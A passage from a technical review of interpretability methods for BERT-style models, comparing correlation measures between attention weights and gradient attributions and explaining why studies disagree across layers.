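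These conflicts make small differences between methods hard to interpret, but large differences remain informative. Wu and Ong compared deleting words by rank with deleting the same number at random, which also damages the text. If deletion by rank hardly lowers accuracy more than random deletion does, damage to the text is a poor explanation for the ranking's failure. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since one ranking might favour words whose loss makes a sentence especially odd. But that would tend to exaggerate a method's success, so it can't easily explain why attention failed.

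Rollout's results are less consistent. It beat integrated gradients in You and colleagues' second test, but Ferrando and colleagues found the reverse on SST-2, using a different BERT model and erasure procedure. In both studies, rollout did much worse than the best available method. That gap is stronger evidence against using rollout to find the important words than any low correlation with gradients, but it doesn't show how accurately a single layer's weights describe that layer.

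## Whether to use Pearson or rank correlation

Most of the evidence on BERT's layers consists of correlations, and their size depends on the coefficient used. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, as did Neely and colleagues. Jukić and colleagues argue that Pearson's is better, because in most texts a few words matter and the rest have scores near zero. The order of the low-scoring words is mostly noise, but a rank correlation counts it as much as the order of the important ones. In a sentence of 20 tokens with three important ones, 136 of the 190 token pairs consist of two unimportant tokens. The ranks of the top words can also be unstable when their scores are nearly equal.

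### The seven-word example

Jukić and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary attribution methods that explain why a model labelled a sentence as positive:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | .01 | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .01 | .80 |

Both methods rank "great" first, so they agree on the order of the six pairs that include it but disagree on the other 15. Kendall's correlation is therefore $(6 - 15)/21 = -0.43$, and Spearman's is −0.25. Pearson's is 0.99. Anyone looking at the two heatmaps would conclude that the model relied on "great", and only Pearson's correlation reflects this.

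A small change to the example strengthens the case for Pearson. If we swap method B's scores for "The" and "great", the methods disagree about the one word that matters. Pearson falls from 0.99 to −0.16, but Kendall falls only from −0.43 to −0.52.

The same problem occurs in real rankings. When *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) compared ways of ranking the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia, the millions of unimportant pages largely determined the Kendall correlations. Ranking pages by their number of incoming links gave a top 20 very similar to that of PageRank, which gives more credit to links from highly ranked pages, yet the correlation between the two rankings was 0.75. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. A third measure put obscure pages such as lists of members of parliament in its top 20, but had a correlation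 of 0.92 with a measure whose top 20 looked sensible.

However, the Pearson correlation of 0.99 in the seven-word example reflects little more than the methods' agreement about one token, "great", which accounts for 85% of the squared deviations in each list. Without it, the other six pairs of scores lie on a descending straight line, and the Pearson correlation is −1.

That is fine if the dominant token is a word like "great". But in BERT the dominant token is often [SEP], which lowered Pearson from 0.99 to 0.24 in the earlier six-token example. Jukić and colleagues' argument therefore supports Pearson only after the researcher has checked which token dominates.

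### Why a higher coefficient is not a better one

Jukić and colleagues also compared the coefficients on real models. They fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on each of four classification tasks and measured how well pairs of attribution methods, not including attention, agreed over the whole test set. Pearson was consistently higher than Kendall, and they took this as a sign that trivial differences in rank had lowered the Kendall values.

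But the two coefficients have different scales. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the relation for normally distributed data with a true Pearson correlation of $\rho$:

$$E(\tau) = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin \rho$$

For $\rho = 0.54$, the expected Kendall correlation is 0.36, even if there is no extra noise among the unimportant tokens. The table applies this formula to the results for integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP:

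| Dataset | Pearson | Kendall | Kendall expected from Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Long film reviews | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Subjective or objective snippets | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Question types | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On SST-2, the difference in scale accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.23 gap between the coefficients. This estimate is rough because attribution scores are not normally distributed, but it leaves much less of the gap to be explained by noisy ranks. Comparing Pearson with Spearman would be more informative, since their scales are nearly the same. For normal data with $\rho = 0.54$ and many tokens, Spearman should be about 0.52.

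The choice of coefficient also barely affects which methods appear to agree best. On SST-2, the order is the same under both coefficients: integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree most, followed by DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP (Kendall 0.19, Pearson 0.34), DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (0.10 and 0.20), and DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP (0.09 and 0.17).

Even a real increase in agreement wouldn't show that a coefficient is better at measuring faithfulness. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging methods by their agreement assumes that most are close to the truth, an assumption they cannot verify. If two methods explain a prediction differently, a good coefficient should be low.

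The results for attention are mixed. Neely and colleagues say that Spearman and Pearson gave results similar to Kendall's. But on the hockey and baseball posts, Mohankumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.72, while Jain and Wallace found Kendall correlations of about 0.1. For normal data, a Pearson correlation of 0.72 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.51, so the difference in scale between the two coefficients explains only about a third of the gap. Noisy ranks or a few dominant words may explain some of the rest, but the two studies also used different models.

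Correlations can differ as much between studies as between coefficients. For integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP in DistilBERT on SST-2, Neely and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.50, and Jukić and colleagues found 0.31. Both studies used the same coefficient, type of model and pair of methods, so the difference of 0.19 must come from other details, such as training, the choice of test sentences or the settings of the attribution methods.

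### The case for ranks

Rank correlations don't assume that the two scores have a linear relation. As Xu and colleagues note, Spearman and Kendall equal 1 whenever one score always rises with the other, whatever the shape of the curve. Attention weights come from an exponential function, so their relation to gradient scores may well be curved. Suppose the softmax receives inputs of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for seven tokens, and the gradient shares are proportional to these inputs. Attention and gradients then rank the tokens identically, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.81, because the softmax increases the differences between the largest inputs more than those between the smallest.

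Practitioners also seem to distrust the raw numbers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods, and 24 said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. This is a weaker objection to Pearson than it sounds, because changing the units or adding a constant to every score does not affect the correlation. But Pearson does need the relation to be roughly linear, and few of the methods give reason to expect that.

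The other advantage of rank correlation is that one heavily attended token can't dominate it, as it can with Pearson. Each token appears in $2/n$ of all pairs, so moving one from last place to first in a 34-token text changes Kendall's tau by at most 0.12. This is a disadvantage when the prediction depends on one word, because ranking that word last instead of first would also lower tau by at most 0.12.

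Noise among unimportant words also does not always explain low rank correlations. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed with gradients much better for an averaging encoder than for a BiLSTM, even though both processed texts with the same unimportant words.

### Measures that focus on the top

If the concern is that unimportant words add noise, the simplest solution is to ignore them. Of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information they use, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Krishna and colleagues therefore define feature agreement as the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

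$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

In the seven-word example, both methods put "great" first, so the top-1 overlap is 1. The top three are "great", "is" and "Rashomon" for method A, and "great", "The" and "old" for method B. Only "great" is in both lists, so the top-3 overlap is 0.33. Two random rankings of $n$ tokens have an expected top-$k$ overlap of $k/n$, which is 0.14 for the top one and 0.43 for the top three. The methods therefore agree perfectly at $k = 1$ but less than expected by chance at $k = 3$.

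Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. For features the user chooses, they compute Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order. Without ties, this share is Kendall's coefficient rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two signed measures make little sense for attention weights, which have no sign.

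The stricter versions can give very different results from simple overlap. For an LSTM that classified news articles, Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Gradients and gradient times input had a feature agreement of 0.61, but rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

Choosing $k$ is the main difficulty. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six attribution methods on DistilBERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement rose with $k$ for most pairs of methods, as it must when $k$ approaches the length of the sentence. A fixed $k$ can also separate two tokens with nearly equal scores, or include tokens that hardly matter.

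One proposal is to choose $k$, the number of top-scoring tokens to compare, separately for each method and sentence by counting the peaks, which are tokens that score above both neighbours and above the sentence's mean. This gave an average of 4.5 tokens for one version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators marked about four. For gradient times input, agreement with the other methods improved by 0.10 compared with $k = 1$, but by only 0.02 compared with $k = 4$. The method skips an important token if its neighbour scores higher, which is a problem for phrases such as "not good".

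Weighted rank correlations avoid a sharp cutoff. Vigna's version of Kendall gives each pair of tokens a weight $w_{ij}$. Without ties, it is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, \operatorname{sgn}(a_i - a_j)\, \operatorname{sgn}(c_i - c_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Equal weights give the ordinary coefficient. If each token has a weight of 1 divided by its rank, and a pair's weight is the sum of its two tokens' weights, the correlation in the seven-word example rises from −0.43 to −0.02. Multiplying the two weights instead gives 0.22. The researcher also has to decide whose ranking determines the weights, attention's or the gradient's. In this example it makes no difference, but usually it would.

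Neither version of Kendall can compare two top-$k$ lists that contain different words. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, prefer rank-biased overlap for this reason. It averages the overlap of the top one, top two, top three and so on, with weights that shrink at each step. A parameter sets how quickly they shrink, and choosing it replaces choosing $k$. Vigna notes that this measure is not strictly a correlation, because reversing a list need not give the lowest possible value.

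### Measures that compare the shares directly

Attention weights and gradient shares are both non-negative and sum to 1, so one can also treat them as probability distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each is from their average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(a, c) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j a_j \ln \frac{a_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_j c_j \ln \frac{c_j}{m_j}, \qquad m_j = \frac{a_j + c_j}{2}$$

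The Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit of 0.69, whatever the length of the text. Small differences among unimportant tokens hardly affect it. Unlike Pearson correlation, it also depends on how concentrated the scores are. If attention gives three tokens shares of .8, .1 and .1 and the gradient gives them .4, .3 and .3, the Pearson correlation is exactly 1, but the divergence is 0.09.

Pearson correlation and divergence can lead to opposite conclusions. On a dataset of tweets about drug reactions, Mohankumar and colleagues found that their Diversity LSTM raised the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients from 0.65 to 0.80. The divergence also rose, from 0.08 to 0.12, so the attention and gradient shares moved further apart. On long film reviews, Pearson rose from 0.80 to 0.89 while the divergence stayed at 0.09.

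Cosine similarity is a riskier choice. It resembles Pearson but doesn't subtract the means, so two lists of positive scores always have a positive similarity. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) studied an image model and found Kendall correlations of about 0.05 between attention and importance scores for most test images, but cosine similarities above 0.7. Much of that similarity could come from the scores being positive.

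The table gives the values of these measures for the seven-word example, with and without "great". The weighted Kendall weights each pair of tokens by the sum of their individual weights, and rank-biased overlap gives each step half the weight of the one before.

| Measure | All seven words | Without "great" | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | −1 | Scale and any added constant |
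| Spearman | −0.25 | −1 | Distances between scores |
| Kendall | −0.43 | −1 | Distances between scores |
| Weighted Kendall | −0.02 | −1 | Distances between scores |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | All words but the first |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 0 | Order within the top three, and all other words |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.73 | 0.07 | Distances between scores |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.62 | Whether a score is above its mean |
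| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.03 | 0.13 | Rank order |

If "great" is excluded, the two methods rank the remaining words in exactly opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.62 and their divergence is 0.13 out of a possible 0.69. Neither number means much without a baseline such as shuffled attention weights.

### Disagreement that no coefficient removes

Changing the model can matter more than changing the coefficient. Jukić and colleagues suspected that attribution methods disagree partly because hidden embeddings mix information from many words. They fine-tuned DistilBERT with an added penalty, called tying, on the average squared distance between each token's final hidden embedding $h_i$ and its input embedding $e_i$:

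$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert_2^2$$

This encourages each hidden embedding to stay close to its own word. On SST-2, the average Pearson correlation over all pairs of attribution methods rose from 0.28 to 0.60, and the average Kendall correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.33, while the F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Both coefficients also rose on the other three datasets, though by less on the long film reviews, where Pearson rose from 0.36 to 0.51 and Kendall from 0.18 to 0.24.

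Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the model, and a researcher would reach this conclusion with either coefficient. These results concern attribution methods, so they don't show that tying would bring BERT's attention closer to its gradients. They also don't show that the explanations became more faithful, since the methods could agree more and still share an error.

Jukić and colleagues also tried the conicity penalty that Mohankumar and colleagues had used to separate the hidden states of LSTMs, but it was less effective in DistilBERT. The average Pearson correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.48 on the subjectivity task and from 0.36 to 0.42 on long film reviews, but it didn't improve on SST-2 or the question types. Evidently, making hidden embeddings differ from one another isn't enough to keep each one close to its own word.

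Agreement also depends on the text. On SST-2, without either penalty, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for sentences the model classified correctly in all five rounds of training and 0.36 for those it classified inconsistently. Jukić and colleagues suggest that the consistently correct sentences contain so much evidence for the label that small changes hardly affect the prediction, leaving gradient methods little to measure. A low correlation on such sentences may therefore reflect weak gradients, whether one uses Pearson or rank correlation.

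### Matching the coefficient to the question

Pearson is a natural choice for the within-head comparison because the formula for a head's gradient implies a roughly linear relation when the value vectors are similar. Spearman is a useful check because the extra gradient at the query position can distort Pearson.

In the input-to-head and input-to-prediction comparisons, many nonlinear steps lie between the two scores, so there is no reason to expect a linear relationship. Spearman or Kendall is a safer measure of whether attention ranks tokens in the same order as gradient attribution. That order is also what matters if someone plans to delete tokens by attention rank, as in an erasure test.

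Top-$k$ overlap most directly tests whether an attention heatmap highlights the right words, provided that the researcher leaves out [CLS] and [SEP], tries several values of $k$ and compares the result with chance. It ignores the order of words like "the" and "was", which matters little for this purpose. Pearson without the special tokens is a reasonable alternative that needs no $k$. Jensen-Shannon divergence is appropriate if the shares themselves matter, for example if a user will read a weight of 0.4 as 40% of the importance.

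Reporting both Pearson and a rank correlation takes little extra work, and comparing them can show how attention and gradients differ. A high Pearson with a low rank correlation suggests that they agree on one or two dominant tokens but order the rest differently, as in the seven-word example. A low Pearson with a high rank correlation suggests a curved relation or a token that dominates only one of the lists, as [SEP] did in the six-token example. In either case, the researcher should check which tokens cause the difference before deciding whether attention and gradients agree.

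## Why studies report different patterns across layers

Even among studies that use the same coefficient, the agreement between attention and gradients can stay high, fall, dip in the middle, stay flat or rise from the first layer to the last. Pascual and colleagues studied the pretrained BERT-base, Abnar and Zuidema studied their small six-layer model and a DistilBERT, and Modarressi and colleagues studied a fine-tuned BERT-base.

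| Model | Text or task | Comparison | Attention row | Coefficient | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT-base | MNLI texts, no task | Within-head | All positions, each head | Pearson, Spearman | High at every depth |
| Pretrained BERT-base | MNLI texts, no task | Input-to-head | All positions, each head | Pearson, Spearman | Falls with depth |
| Six-layer model | Verb number | Input-to-prediction | [CLS], mean of heads | Spearman | 0.53, 0.16, −0.06, 0.00, 0.24, 0.46 |
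| DistilBERT | SST-2 | Input-to-prediction | [CLS], mean of heads | Spearman | 0.12 (layer 1), 0.09 (3), 0.08 (5), 0.09 (6) |
| Fine-tuned BERT-base | SST-2 | Input-to-prediction | [CLS], vector lengths | Spearman | −0.50 (layer 1), 0.28 (6), 0.40 (12) |

The scores for the fine-tuned BERT-base are lengths of weighted value vectors rather than raw attention.

The dip in the six-layer model also appeared when Abnar and Zuidema used their erasure test, blank-out, instead of gradients. The correlations across the six layers were 0.69, 0.10, −0.11, −0.09, 0.20 and 0.29. Abnar and Zuidema averaged over 2,000 sentences, so sampling error is only about 0.01.

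### Which output and which row

Most of the conflict comes from two choices: the output whose gradient the researchers compute, and the positions whose attention they use.

In the input-to-head comparison, agreement falls with depth because each layer mixes information between tokens. In the input-to-prediction comparison, the gradient scores are the same for every layer, so any change in agreement across layers comes from the attention weights. The studies in the table that made this second comparison used only the attention of [CLS].

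The classifier uses only the final hidden embedding of [CLS], so the [CLS] row of attention weights is the only row in each head of the last layer that affects the prediction. The other rows affect only the hidden embeddings at their own positions, which are not used afterwards. In a text of 34 tokens, this applies to 33 of the 34 rows in each head. In the layer before, every row can affect the prediction, because [CLS] can attend to every position in the last layer.

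Attention in late layers can therefore lose its link to input words overall, while the attention of [CLS] in those layers follows the prediction. The role of the [CLS] row is a fact about the architecture, and the falling and rising correlations are measurements. The idea that this role explains the correlations is an inference, since none of the three studies made both comparisons on one model. A direct test would make both comparisons at each layer of one fine-tuned BERT, for the [CLS] row and for the other rows.

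In layer 1, the input vector at [CLS] is identical for every text, because its token, position and sentence label never change. Each head's [CLS] query is therefore constant, so the score it gives a word before the softmax depends only on the word and its position. A constant query can still suit a task like verb number, where finding nouns helps, and Abnar and Zuidema trained their model for that task alone. This may explain their correlation of 0.53 in layer 1. BERT's constant query comes mostly from pretraining and is less likely to favour words that express sentiment.

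A correlation of −0.50, though, means that the two measures tend to rank tokens in opposite orders. Special tokens and punctuation could account for much of this. Suppose that in a 20-token sentence, [CLS], [SEP] and the full stop had the three highest attention scores and the three lowest gradient scores, with the other words in random order. Spearman's correlation would then average −0.38. Computing the correlation without these tokens would show whether they are responsible.

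Studies that use the same output and attention row can still report different correlations. On SST-2, the last layer's correlation is 0.09 for DistilBERT and 0.40 for BERT-base, although both studies used the prediction's gradient and the [CLS] row. Modarressi and colleagues included vector lengths, and they point out that Abnar and Zuidema used the sum of each token's gradient instead of gradient times input. If the derivatives keep their signs, this sum can be small even when the response is strong. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but a sum of zero. Because the studies also used different models, it is impossible to tell which difference matters most.

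In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) separate some of these causes. They studied speech recognition models in which an encoder processes the audio and a decoder then writes the text. Cross-attention weights set how much each encoder output vector contributes to the decoder. Instead of gradients, the researchers used an erasure test that masked parts of the audio and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities.

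In a model with six decoder layers, the Pearson correlation between these effects and cross-attention was 0.11 in layer 1, 0.44 in layer 3 and 0.59 in layer 6. The correlation was higher in layers closer to the prediction, even though all six layers attend to the same encoder output and so to equally mixed audio vectors.

Papi and colleagues then masked the encoder's output vectors instead of the audio. The correlation in layer 5 rose from 0.58 to 0.75, which suggests that mixing in the encoder had lowered it. In the first two layers it stayed below 0.2, so mixing wasn't the main reason for the weak agreement there. The experiment supports the explanation for BERT only by analogy, because BERT has no cross-attention and its vectors continue to mix from layer to layer.

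### Attention to [SEP]

Different tokens dominate attention at different depths, which can also change how the correlation varies across layers. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) ran pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Early heads gave a lot of attention to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and late heads to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP], whereas an even spread over 128 tokens would give the two [SEP] tokens in each segment about 1/64 of the attention.

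Clark and colleagues also computed the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, attention to [SEP] becomes high, but the gradients for those attention weights become very small. They suggest that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op" when its usual function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

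Clark and colleagues doubt that [SEP] collects context, though Pascual and colleagues later argued that it does. If it did, [SEP] should attend broadly to the text, but it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

Attention to [SEP] can matter even when its gradient is small, because it leaves less weight for the words. If the other weights stay fixed, the derivative of a head's output with respect to the weight $a_{ij}$ is the value vector $v_j$. A small gradient for [SEP] therefore fits the finding of Kobayashi and colleagues that its value vectors are short where its weights are large. But the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so one weight can't change alone. Suppose [SEP] has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.9, and a word has a value of 5 and a weight of 0.1. The output is 0.5, and raising only the weight of [SEP] doesn't change it. Moving 0.05 of attention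 from the word to [SEP] halves the output to 0.25.

This supports a warning in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of BERT research, against relying only on attention between words. The review also notes that after fine-tuning, [SEP] and [CLS] get a lot of attention, depending on the task. Fine-tuning may therefore change the curve for pretrained BERT partly by changing the attention weights of these special tokens.

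### Gradients with respect to the attention weights

Like Serrano and Smith, Clark and colleagues took gradients with respect to the attention weights. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, developed this approach into a score for each link between two positions. They applied integrated gradients to the attention weights of one layer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{m} A\right)}{\partial A_h}$$

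Here $A$ contains the weights of all heads in the layer, $A_h$ contains those of head $h$, and $F$ is the model's output for a class. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The path starts with all the layer's attention weights at zero and raises each in proportion to its actual value. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps.

The formula gives a low score to a link with a large weight if that link hardly affects the prediction. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and a word a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, the value vector for [SEP] would add 0.02 to the class score, and the one for the word would add 5. If the score is linear in the head's output, the gradient is constant along the path, so the attributions are $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$ for [SEP] and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ for the word.

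Hao and colleagues examined a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. For a pair of sentences that the model labelled a contradiction, the links with [SEP] had fairly large attention weights but little attribution. Most of the attribution went to links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

They also removed heads from every layer in order of attribution or of average attention weight. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in each layer greatly reduced accuracy, while removing heads by attention weight had a smaller effect. A head's average attention weight is a poor guide to its importance because each row of weights sums to 1, which makes the average over the complete table the same for every head.

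In the last layer, almost all links between [CLS] and other tokens had positive attribution. This is evidence that the last [CLS] row contributes to the prediction, and it is more direct than a correlation. It also suggests that [CLS] draws on most of the text rather than a few words. Clark and colleagues also found broad [CLS] attention in the last layer of pretrained BERT, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Attention this broad may limit how well the row singles out the important words.

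Attention attribution would be a poor independent standard for judging attention weights because it multiplies the integrated gradient by the weight, which builds in some agreement. The integration path also passes through weights that sum to less than 1, which a softmax can't produce. The scores therefore leave out how a head would redistribute its attention, as do the gradients Clark and colleagues used.

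### Texts longer than 64 tokens

In a long text, part of a row of attention weights may have no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues showed this by counting how many ways the weights can change without changing the output.

At one position, the output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where each value vector has 64 numbers. If we add $x_j$ to each weight, the output stays the same when

$$\sum_j x_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j x_j = 0$$

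The first condition consists of 64 equations, and the second adds one more by keeping the sum of the weights at 1. With $n$ tokens there are $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - 65$ independent changes are possible, or at least 63 for a text of 128 tokens. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change never makes one negative. The weights therefore stop being unique soon after the text exceeds the head size of 64.

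Very different attention weights can give the same output. For example, if a head's value vectors have just one number each, and three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, the weights (.2, .6, .2) and (.5, 0, .5) both give an output of 1, even though the second token has the largest weight in the first set and zero in the second.

Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel. The directions to remove are the rows $x$ for which $xV = 0$, where $V$ contains the value vectors, one per row. Effective attention is

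$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(V)}(A)$$

with $\mathrm{LN}(V)$ as the set of all such directions. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, .2, .4), which also gives an output of 1. These numbers sum to 0.6, because effective attention does not have to sum to 1, and in other cases it can be negative.

On the Wikipedia segments, the Pearson correlation between raw and effective attention was 1 for texts of up to 64 tokens and fell as texts became longer. The middle-layer peak of attention on [SEP] also disappeared with effective attention. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compared the two measures on BERT models fine-tuned for five tasks. In MRPC, the share of attention maps with vertical stripes, which usually show attention to special tokens, fell from 32% with raw attention to 13% with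 effective attention. In the last layer's [CLS] row, [SEP] and punctuation generally lost weight, but [CLS] did not. Kobayashi and colleagues, who used vector lengths instead, found that the contribution of [CLS] was small too.

For SST-2, the share with vertical stripes fell only from 18% to 15%. Most of its sentences are far shorter than 64 tokens, so effective attention should normally have equalled raw attention. Padding to the maximum of 128 tokens might explain the difference. If so, part of the correction relied on empty positions that a head can't attend to.

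Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof does not account for how a head produces its weights. The head computes the scores before the softmax by multiplying queries by keys, which have only 64 numbers each. The table of scores for a text therefore has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 64 rows. Many alternative tables of weights would require scores of higher rank, which no queries and keys of this size could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, though still not reliably unique. The objection is even stronger for a trained head, because its query and key matrices are already fixed.

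Pascual and colleagues excluded texts of more than 64 tokens to avoid non-unique attention weights, so such weights can't explain the falling curve in the table. They could affect the six-layer model at much shorter lengths. That model divides vectors of 128 numbers among eight heads, leaving 16 per head, so alternative weights exist for texts of 18 tokens or more. Non-unique weights don't undermine within-head agreement, because the reason for that agreement doesn't depend on text length.

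### Fine-tuning and model size

Sun and Marasović found that fine-tuning changes both raw and effective attention most in the last two layers. Results from a pretrained model are therefore least likely to carry over to a fine-tuned one in those layers.

Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, measured how such changes relate to predictions. Their BERT chose among five answers to a question. For each answer, they measured the attention from its main concept to the main concept in the question, such as "bird". They then counted how often the model chose the answer with the strongest attention, which would be 20% by chance. In the last layer, this rate averaged 46% across heads when they had fine-tuned the whole model, and 28% when they had trained only the classifier.

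They also fine-tuned versions with the classifier attached after earlier layers. The figure was 34% with the classifier after layer 4, 21% after layer 8 and 46% after layer 12. This resembles the dip in the six-layer model, though it measures agreement with the chosen answer rather than with gradients.

The result complicates the explanation based on [CLS]. These links start from the answer's words, so in the last layer they can't affect the prediction, yet they match it far more often than chance. Late attention can therefore match a prediction without contributing to it, and a rising curve alone doesn't show that attention is faithful. The match may arise because all positions share the same query and key matrices, so training that improves the [CLS] row also changes the others. Cui and colleagues report a similar trend for attention attribution, which is hard to interpret in the last layer,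 where links from the answer's words should have an attribution of exactly zero.

Model size matters because the same relative depth can involve different amounts of mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* estimates that other positions supply 37% of an attention block's output in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, but only 15% in BERT-large, which has 24. The figure for BERT-base is 19%. Multiplying the remaining shares gives a rough estimate of how much of a final vector has stayed at its own position throughout:

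| Model | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | $0.63^{2}$ | 40% |
| BERT-base | $0.81^{12}$ | 8% |
| BERT-large | $0.85^{24}$ | 2% |

The calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks and any content that leaves a position and later returns to it. Still, its 8% for BERT-base is close to the median gradient share of 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured. Larger models mix less in each layer but more in total, so a correlation measured in the last layer of a small model is weak evidence about the last layer of a large one.

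### Combining heads and layers

Averaging attention across heads before computing the correlation can raise the result. In the last decoder layer of the speech model, the eight heads had correlations between 0.32 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.41. When Papi and colleagues averaged the heads' attention first, the correlation was 0.59. The levels of the curves for separate heads and for averaged heads in the table of layer patterns are therefore not directly comparable.

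Combining layers can make a larger difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using attention to score the segments of a prompt in Llama and Qwen language models. Scores from the mean and the maximum of the attention weights agreed well, with a squared correlation between 0.67 and 0.96, but attention rollout was almost unrelated to either, at no more than 0.054. Two studies could therefore use the same model, texts and gradients and still reach different conclusions because they scored attention differently.

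*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a transformer trained on data with 72 variables, rollout gave every position nearly the same row of scores at a depth of 11 layers. If each layer reduced the largest difference between rows to 80% of its previous size, 7% of the difference would remain after 12 layers and 0.5% after 24. The [CLS] row would then be nearly the same as any other and reflect little of what [CLS] itself attends to.

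The gap may be smaller in BERT. In Llama and Qwen, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the first tokens of a text. BERT has no such restriction, so its rollout scores lack this bias.

Chlenski and colleagues also found that attention was very similar between models but explained little about their predictions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the mean attention scores of two models had a median squared correlation of 0.90, but one model's mean attention explained a median of only 0.5% of the variation in another model's response to removing segments. The second figure may be low partly because attention scores are unsigned and the effects of removal are signed. Even so, finding the same attention pattern in several models is not evidence that the pattern explains their predictions.
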